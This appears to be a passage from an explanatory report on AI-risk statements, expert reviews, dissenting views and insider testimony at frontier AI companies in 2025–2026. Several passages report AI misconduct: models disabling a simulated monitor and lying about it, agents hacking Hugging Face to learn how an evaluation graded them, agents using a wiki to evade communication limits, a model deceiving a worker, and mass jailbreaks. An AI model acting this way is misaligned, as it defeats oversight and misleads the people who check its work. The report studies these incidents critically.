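### Red lines and a prohibition

Two campaigns in autumn 2025 asked for limits that would last longer than six months. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly that September, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do or be used for, with "robust enforcement mechanisms." The organizers offered examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but did not ask signatories to endorse any particular one.

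That openness probably helped attract people from the companies. Signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security. More than 300 prominent people signed, including former presidents and Nobel laureates. They supported having limits, but a company could back the call and then oppose every limit that affected its own models. By early December 2026 governments had not concluded such an agreement.

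The other campaign was aimed at the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would be lifted only after there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do this safely and controllably, along with "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

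The demand for consensus would make expert disagreement a reason to stop, whereas companies can usually cite it as a reason to continue. The surveys suggest that experts would stay divided for a long time. The signatories did not say how anyone would measure consensus, or how a regulator could recognize superintelligence before a company had built it.

### A request from inside the companies

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of "a real risk" that AI development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

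According to the statement's page, it has 1,171 signatories. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported a slightly lower number on the first day, and Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported a higher one the next day. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Shengjia Zhao (Meta's chief scientist) and Anca Dragan (who leads AI safety at Google). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

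That headline overstates the request. The employees asked for the means to slow down in case the world needs them, and did not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, had talked to many of the signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". Some wanted more than the shared text asked for. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, added a personal comment: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

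The signatories explained that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed but wrote that he would like the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. His comment points to a weakness in the request, since companies can start working out how to check on each other without a government, even though they need one to enforce a joint slowdown.

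### The paper on an intelligence explosion

The July statement was too short to explain why automated research might run out of control. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) makes that case at length. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who is also a vice president at Meta. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Their names mean more here than on a letter because co-authors have to answer for a full argument rather than a short statement, although 22 people are unlikely to agree on every sentence.

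Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean AI compressing years of AI progress into months or less. In the loop they describe, AI systems act like a larger and faster research workforce as they take over more research tasks, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. The first half of this loop is already visible at Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

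Whether the loop would speed up depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. Roughly, *r* is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time total research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means a larger workforce.

- If *r* is below 1, the extra workforce does not make up for the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and progress fades.
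- If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at the same rate.
- If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if *r* stayed that high and nothing else slowed it down, AI would be progressing ten times as fast as it is today within about a year and a half.

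Other obstacles may well break the loop. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and the evidence is mixed on whether a shortage would be enough to break it. A large training run can take three months or more. Some research tasks may be very hard to automate, and nobody has good data on which ones. Chan and colleagues discuss all these obstacles, call the evidence preliminary and accept that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to set off an explosion. They give reasons to take the possibility seriously but don't estimate how likely it is.

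Their requests go further than those in the July statement. They say governments should consider requiring companies to report how much of their research is automated, having outsiders test systems before companies use them internally, and limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. These requirements would apply to the companies that employ some of the co-authors. They also warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow down every company except a favored one.

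### Which statements the developers' leaders signed

| Date | Request | Developers' leaders |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
| May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed |
| September 2025 | Agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 | Pachocki and Zaremba of OpenAI signed |
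| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign |
| July 2026 | Develop tools for slowing down together | Amodei, Pachocki and Zhao signed |
| September 2026 | Require reporting and prepare ways to limit the pace | Pachocki and Clark were co-authors |

The companies' leaders signed statements that were general or addressed to governments, but not those that would have stopped their own work. Critics can reasonably see this as a way to sound responsible without giving anything up. The companies' best answer is that a binding rule for everyone would constrain them more than a voluntary pause, which any of them could abandon. That answer will be much more convincing if they support such a rule once a legislature has drafted one.

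### What a signature count can show

A list of signatures can show that prominent people hold a view, which matters when others call that view fringe. The organizers of the extinction statement said they wanted to make it easier to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. But readers can't tell from a list what share of a field agrees, because nobody counts the people who read the text and declined to sign, or who never saw it.

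The number of people who signed the extinction statement doesn't show what share of AI researchers agreed with it. Even if the first 350 signers were all AI researchers, they would equal less than 2 percent of the roughly 20,000 researchers whose addresses AI Impacts found later that year. Most of those researchers probably never received an invitation to sign, so the same 350 names could have come from a field in which 5 percent of people agreed with the statement or one in which 80 percent did.

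Only employees of frontier companies could sign *Pacing the Frontier*, but it is still unclear what total to compare the 1,171 signatories with, because Google and Meta employ tens of thousands of people who have nothing to do with building AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement, which made it safer for their employees to sign and perhaps more awkward for them to refuse.

Larger signature totals are often less informative about expert opinion. *California ACR 96*, a state legislative resolution about the Asilomar principles, reports that 1,797 of their 5,720 signatories were AI or robotics researchers. The superintelligence statement gathered more than 134,000 signatures, mostly from the general public, and at one stage the Future of Life Institute included 5,000 signatures from a separate petition in its count.

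The totals can also be unreliable. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the pause letter had over 50,000 signatures within two months, but its page now lists 31,810. The organizers may have removed names they could not verify. The list briefly included LeCun, who had not signed. The Center for AI Safety avoided false signatures by confirming each signatory by email or in person.

The numbers of signatures can't be added together either, because the lists overlap. Song signed the extinction statement, the call for red lines and *Pacing the Frontier*, and then co-wrote the September paper. Hinton and Bengio appear almost as often. A long series of warnings may therefore come from a fairly stable group of people, and is weaker evidence of growing agreement than it looks.

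### Publicity and regulatory capture

Critics have suspected since 2023 that company leaders sign these statements for their own benefit. Pixel Envy called the extinction statement "self-serving" and contrasted Altman's signature with his resistance to rules that he and his peers had no part in writing. One suspicion is that the warnings are good publicity for the products. Another is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. For example, expensive safety requirements would inconvenience OpenAI but could ruin a small competitor.

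A related complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can deal with several risks at once.

Publicity is a poor explanation for the statements as a whole, because Russell, Bengio and many other professors signed the same sentence as Altman and had no chatbot to sell. Professors can also gain attention and funding from a frightening forecast, but that is a different motive, and it would apply to almost any scientific warning. Signing has also had a downside for the companies, since the plaintiffs in San Francisco are now using their leaders' warnings against them in court. Even if someone signed for purely cynical reasons, that would not be evidence about whether the danger is real.

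Regulatory capture is a more serious concern because it involves the proposed remedy, not just the warning. A company can be sincerely worried and still prefer rules that protect its position. The slowdown requested in July 2026 could either weaken or protect the leading companies, depending on its terms. Limiting only the most advanced models would let weaker competitors catch up, but a slowdown that also made it hard for newcomers to train large models would preserve the leaders' advantage. The employees left those details to governments, so the charge can only be tested against the rules their companies go on to support or oppose.

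## Expert reviews and published dissent

Expert reviews can present the evidence and disagreement that a signed statement leaves out. The main review for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Bengio chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

### How the International AI Safety Report works

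*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was written and reviewed. More than 30 people wrote the text, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A complete draft then went to senior advisers, to reviewers from companies and civil society, and to a panel nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The writers made the changes they thought appropriate.

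Governments choose some of the reviewers but have no veto. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, government delegates approve the summaries line by line. The countries that nominate reviewers include China but not the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft are all listed as industry reviewers. This is better evidence that developers know about the warnings than a chief executive's signature on a one-sentence statement, because staff at each company were given the full argument and a chance to object.

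Bengio did not pick only allies for the review he chairs, though his public warnings might make a skeptic distrust it. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, a leading critic of extinction forecasts, was one of the writers. His co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as were Hinton, Russell and Dietterich. According to a disclaimer at the front, the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual involved, including Bengio, so being a contributor does not show that someone agrees with any particular sentence.

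The contributors do not vote or publish minority opinions. Where experts differ, the writers describe the positions and cite works on each side. For example, they cite six works for the view that AI could plausibly cause human extinction and four for the view that it could not, but they don't estimate how many experts hold either view.

### What the 2026 edition found

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They write that "experts disagree about the likelihood and potential severity of loss of control scenarios." Some experts expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how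 they will tend to behave, and how much access people will give them.

There was more agreement about existing systems, which the writers judged incapable of causing a loss of control. In laboratories, researchers had seen some of the behavior that a loss of control would require. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated monitoring system and then made false statements about it. But agents failed at long tasks and lost track of what they were doing.

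Parts of that assessment are now out of date. It relied on evidence from before December 2025, when the best agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By late 2026, the best models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and agents had broken into real servers instead of disabling simulated monitors. The conclusion that no existing system can permanently escape control has held up so far.

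The findings on misuse have stronger support. Criminals and groups linked to governments already use AI in cyberattacks, and in one competition an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. The writers could not say whether attackers or defenders will gain more. On biological weapons, they report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. Critics can object that the companies released the models anyway, though the companies can reply that they added safeguards without waiting for anyone to demonstrate the danger.

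Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that "the evidence base for these risks is uneven". The evidence is robust for harm from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, but for dangers that depend on future capabilities it consists of modeling exercises, controlled experiments and theory. They say this leaves governments with an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench useless rules while waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

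The second edition is also narrower than the first. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left the broader harms to others, including a UN scientific panel. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites the panel's preliminary report of July 2026 alongside Bengio and colleagues' report.

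### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to settle what AI safety researchers should study. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, officials from government safety institutes, and academics from China and the West. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) published the outcome as *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. A committee of eight wrote a draft, sent it to everyone at the meeting, and revised it over several rounds until it reflected points of broad agreement.

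The participants wanted better tests for dangerous abilities, secure ways for outside auditors to examine a model without being able to copy it, and more reliable monitoring of systems in use. Song and colleagues compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but share information about safety.

The participants did not agree on how large the danger is. Song and colleagues acknowledge a "lack of expert consensus on the likelihood of loss of control scenarios" and treat it as a reason for more research. People can want better tests whatever they think the risk is. The committee left out policy, so a company could endorse the whole document without changing what it builds.

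The July 2026 update is more critical of the companies. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods", and that developers need stronger incentives and more accountability before they will adopt best practices. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta are among the contributors. The summary makes a stronger claim than the chapter it draws on, which concludes only that established methods "likely" could have prevented "some" incidents. The meeting took place in May, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

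The update is still cautious about loss of control, and describes the assessment of that risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

### AI as "normal technology"

The most developed alternative to the catastrophe forecasts comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) clarify in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

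Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on how slowly people put inventions to use. A reviewer for the legal journal Jotwell illustrates this with lawyers. After someone invents a better language model, someone has to build it into a legal research tool, and someone else has to persuade law firms to rely on that tool. Each step takes time, and the last can take decades. Organizations are most careful where mistakes would do the most harm, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to see AI work well in minor roles before they trust it with vital ones, which would give society many chances to notice faults.

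This protection fails if AI can do damage before anyone outside the company has adopted it, as happened in 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

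They argue that the incidents support another of their predictions, that AI systems would misbehave visibly long before they could do serious harm. The agents were bad at hiding what they did, people found out, and the public reaction was fierce. This is a fair reading of the known cases, but undetected cases would not be among them, so they cannot show that agents always get caught.

The best reply to the theory concerns automated AI research. A frontier developer that hands its research to AI doesn't need law firms or hospitals to adopt the technology, so the usual obstacles to adoption would hardly slow it down. Chan and colleagues' argument about an intelligence explosion depends on this kind of feedback loop inside AI companies.

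In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the possibility seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think AI is much better at tasks with an easily checked answer than at open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Evidence from late 2026 mostly fits that distinction. Epoch AI reported in November that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its own staff on any task drawn from its work. AI did prove famous conjectures in mathematics and computer science that year, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed in an October post. But a computer can check a proof. The distinction may offer less protection than it seems to, because much AI research consists of changing a program and measuring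 whether it improved, which a computer can also check.

### LeCun's case for safe design

Yann LeCun shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio but, unlike them, is not alarmed about AI risk. After leaving Meta, he founded AMI Labs to build a different kind of AI. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* that he blames the 2026 incidents on poor oversight and design and calls them "totally preventable".

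LeCun thinks today's language models are unlikely to lead to dangerous autonomy because they do not understand the physical world. In Seoul in October 2026, he called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that outside mathematics and software, current AI repeats knowledge people have accumulated, and that progress will be too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly (Park, 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*, in Korean).

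Some of the premises are out of date. In an earlier talk, which Digital Watch summarizes in *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun said that language models use a fixed amount of computation on every response and cannot think at length about a hard problem. Newer models work through intermediate steps and use more computation on harder questions. Bengio and colleagues attribute large gains in mathematics, software and science to this technique.

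His exception for mathematics and software is also large, because hackers attack software and AI researchers write it. A system does not need new ideas to be dangerous. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite a study in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols. Even if the models were only replaying knowledge, they could still help someone make a pathogen.

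In the same earlier talk, LeCun said that machines could reach human level within five to ten years, though probably through other designs. He wants those systems to pursue explicit objectives within built-in guardrails, which would make them safe by construction. He compares the remaining risk to that of flying.

Engineers would have to choose the right objectives and guardrails, which is difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. An explicit objective might avoid that mistake, but only if it captured everything its designers cared about. Air travel became safe through decades of accident investigations and mandatory certification, and AI has no comparable system.

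Even if LeCun's design works, it will not fix the language models companies are selling now. He says developers can fine-tune those models not to give dangerous answers. Fine-tuning helps, but participants in one 2025 competition found more than 60,000 successful ways around the safeguards of 19 AI products, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues.

LeCun told Forlini that the agents in the recent incidents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". Kapoor and Narayanan describe agents that hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them, and others that used an old wiki to get around restrictions on communicating. Nobody had asked the agents to do either. LeCun is partly right, in that the agents were pursuing an assigned goal and had not developed a purpose of their own. But researchers who worry about alignment would answer that pursuing a goal by forbidden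 means is the problem they have been describing.

Bengio is also working on a different design, through his organization LawZero. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had become more optimistic about a technical solution. He and LeCun disagree more about whether developers should slow down in the meantime than about whether safe AI is possible.

### Present harms and the advertising charge

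Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru object to talk of extinction because they think it draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper she had co-written with Bender on the dangers of large language models. In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed wrongful arrests, expanding surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and called these the real threat, rather than AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity".

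Bender has not softened her position. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticized a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders had hosted. Bender also told the BBC that spring that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that hides environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers (Tech Policy Lab, 2026, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*).

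The two complaints, about distraction and about flattery, need different evidence. The International AI Safety Report gives some support to the complaint about distraction, because it dropped bias, privacy and environmental damage to focus on frontier risks. But some people who worry about loss of control also pay attention to other harms. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues discuss sexual deepfakes and suicides involving chatbots in the same chapter as loss of control. They cite an estimate that in a single year, 1.2 million children in 11 countries had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes. Attention to one danger can also help with another, because an independent audit or a duty to report incidents would be useful against both.

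Some critics accuse AI companies of flattering their own products by calling them terrifying, which serves as advertising. Quanta Magazine's *Why do we tell ourselves scary stories about AI* (2026) calls stories like the one in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 "the best advertising money can't buy". The document described how the model had deceived a human worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but it left out the prompts and interventions from people that had steered the model.

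LeCun thinks the warnings are terrible advertising, and told Forlini that they frighten the public and damage the industry. He still distrusts executives, and said in May that those forecasting the loss of white-collar jobs had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Capacity, 2026, *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’*). His company will profit if investors lose faith in language models, so his argument should be judged on its merits too.

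Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, goes further and calls extinction a story that the AI industry has imposed. But Turing, Wiener and Good voiced this fear decades before the industry existed. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) offer the better reply in *The men building AI want us to fear it*. They accept that company leaders may be acting in their own interest when they call for a slowdown, but argue that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

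Events have since weakened one of Bender's premises, that the companies' claims about the power of their AI are unsubstantiated. This was reasonable when the evidence was a story in a company document, but it is much harder to defend now that outsiders have investigated real break-ins by AI agents and new models have increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software more than tenfold. Her other premise, that AI is hurting people today, is as well supported as any claim in the debate.

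### Dissenters who also blame the companies

Developers sometimes benefit from this dissent, because it shows that warnings of extinction are contested. But most dissenters do not defend the companies' conduct. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, told readers not to worry about AI killing everyone by 2030. He added in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that AI is already causing harm and that many of its risks are real.

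Kapoor and Narayanan say that OpenAI's precautions were inadequate, that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that companies should be legally liable for what their agents do. LeCun calls the test environments "leaky and horribly designed" and says that many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

Gebru objects to the product itself. In a 2024 paper with the philosopher Émile Torres, she urged researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety procedures, and not to attempt a machine that does everything. Frontier developers are trying to build such a machine. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy can therefore still accuse them of building an unsafe product against expert advice.

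This is awkward for the companies because critics can accuse them of carelessness without predicting catastrophe. The companies can reply that a missing precaution is easier to see after an accident. They can also quote Kapoor and Narayanan, who say that controlling AI agents is an unsolved problem and that today's methods will fall short as agents improve. That is a good defense against the accusation that every future incident will be the result of negligence, but a weak one for an incident that existing methods would have stopped.

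### Agreed and disputed propositions

These authors broadly agree on the following, although not every one of them has addressed every point.

- AI is already causing serious harm, including fraud and sexual deepfakes.
- No existing system can permanently escape human control.
- Companies could have prevented some recent incidents with methods that already existed.
- Developers need standards or accountability from outside, and good intentions are not enough. LeCun asks for "proper safety standards" in general terms, while Kapoor and Narayanan want legal liability.

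They remain divided on these.

- Whether loss of control is likely enough to justify major precautions now. Bengio believes it is, and LeCun and Bender do not.
- Whether the 2026 incidents were mainly failures of security, as LeCun, Kapoor and Narayanan hold, or early signs that alignment is failing.
- Whether automated research could improve AI faster than institutions can respond.
- Whether to slow frontier development. Bengio wants proof of safety first, LeCun opposes a slowdown, and Kapoor and Narayanan put more weight on controlling agents and preparing society for failures.
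- Whether public warnings about extinction help to reduce the danger or mostly serve the companies that issue them.

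## Testimony from people inside the companies

People who have worked at AI companies can describe what staff knew and how managers reacted when someone raised a danger, which surveys and expert reviews cannot show. Several have spoken publicly since 2024, some after resigning, some after losing their jobs, and others while still employed.

### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. They had led its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team, and within weeks Altman announced a new Safety and Security Committee that he would help lead (Morris, 2024, *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*).

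That month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a promise never to criticize the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former AI company employees published a letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat reprinted. Eleven of the signatories were from OpenAI and two were from Google DeepMind. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have little obligation to share it. Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to let staff raise concerns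 anonymously with regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who go public after other routes fail.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It also pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and the new committee, but neither met the request for a channel to people outside the company.

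The letter is good evidence that some staff felt unable to speak, but it disclosed no specific danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* discussed what the letter left out. The signatories could fairly answer that they wrote it because of confidentiality agreements.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left. He suspected those who left shared his view that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails", but he could not speak for all of them.

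### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and accused both of "gambling with our lives".

Nolan reported that Coxon made a different charge against each company. Coxon said that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that Anthropic's staff do understand them, but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as responsible. The second charge is closer to the critics' claim that developers know about the danger and carry on regardless.

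Coxon argued that both companies' safety work is inadequate to the pressure they are under, and that private companies should not make such decisions alone, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He did not allege that the work was fake. Today's systems were not his main worry. He told WIRED that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

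He also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. He was concerned about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He had worked at Anthropic for only four months, so he may have missed a good deal, both good and bad. His testimony is much better evidence of what his colleagues believed than of any specific lapse.

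Anthropic replied that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has "always been transparent" about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development. Its reply contradicts little of what Coxon said about Anthropic beyond his conclusion that it is acting irresponsibly.

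Executives at both companies have said that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models usually seem to follow users' intentions better. Nolan points out that when these models don't, the consequences can be more severe. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. The training began about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

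### Personal estimates of the risk

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here" and gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but wrote that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". He later clarified that he considers today's models low-risk but worries about future ones, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

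The admission about the plan is better evidence than the percentage, because the person who leads the alignment work is very well placed to know whether a plan exists.

Several other people in the industry gave their views that month.

| Person | Position | Statement | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, alignment science lead | More than 10% chance that AI kills all humans | Within a decade |
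| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind, research scientist | At least 10% chance of human extinction | None quoted |
| Jason Wolfe | OpenAI, technical staff | Does not know his probability of "literal extinction" | None |
| Paul Christiano | Former OpenAI researcher | "Meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" |

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Amodei's own estimate is between 10 and 25 percent. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38 percent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10 percent chance, so these insiders hold a view common in their field. Hubinger's estimate is more extreme than a comparison with the survey suggests, because it covers only ten years.

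The estimates are not independent. These people read each other's work, and 10 percent is a convenient round number. Nanda, who called his own figure "ridiculously high", had also signed the 2024 letter, so his concern was not new.

Christiano ran OpenAI's alignment research until 2021 and wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei and others. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported his statement, which described a risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In 2023 he had put the chance of an eventual AI takeover at 22 percent, so the main change is that he now thinks it could happen soon. He has not worked at OpenAI for years, and his statement is an expert's judgment about AI, not evidence of what OpenAI's managers discuss.

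### Accounts of the companies' priorities

David Robinson, who had led OpenAI's transparency work, complained that the company sprinted from one launch to the next. His complaint was more about the company's conduct than about the probability of harm, and his role had given him a closer view of its launches than most researchers have. OpenAI said it was taking more care, which was more credible because it had just shelved a launch. The two accounts could both be accurate, since a company can stop one unsafe model and still rush others.

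Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, collected video testimonies from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for the site frominside.ai. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes them. The speakers said their employers celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment engineer at OpenAI, said the companies were "racing each other, kind of blindfolded".

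Rosie Campbell, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that before she left in 2024, the company was becoming more siloed and it was getting harder to influence the technology's direction. She said constant reorganizations made the problem worse. Only an insider could supply this kind of detail, though it is two years old.

By then, the companies' leaders had also called for caution. Amodei published an essay in September asking the industry to slow down, and Altman quickly agreed. OpenAI also said it was holding back a model more powerful than those it had released. But Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models that month. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, told Reuters, "Their version of pacing the frontier is 'don't speed up a lot.'"

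In November, the news site Axios reported on interviews with more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the safety debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Some said executives did not grasp how serious the risks were. According to Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026), at least 24 said researchers could not control the most advanced models. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model from the public while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe".

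Wright (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* that some researchers were confident people would always be able to outsmart and control AI, while others wanted to halt all training of new models. Anonymity protects sources from retaliation, but it also prevents readers from checking whether a source works on the models in question.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

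The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1, 2026, that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said the fired employees had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan. It also told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not specify the violations.

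The three each gave their own account of what had happened, and Forlini (2026) collected these accounts in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. He said the company told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
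- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not act on her request to remove it.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor. He believed OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

On October 8 they published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They denied leaking concerns about monitoring Astra to The Information, a technology news site, and said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also warned that the dismissals were making former colleagues afraid to speak.

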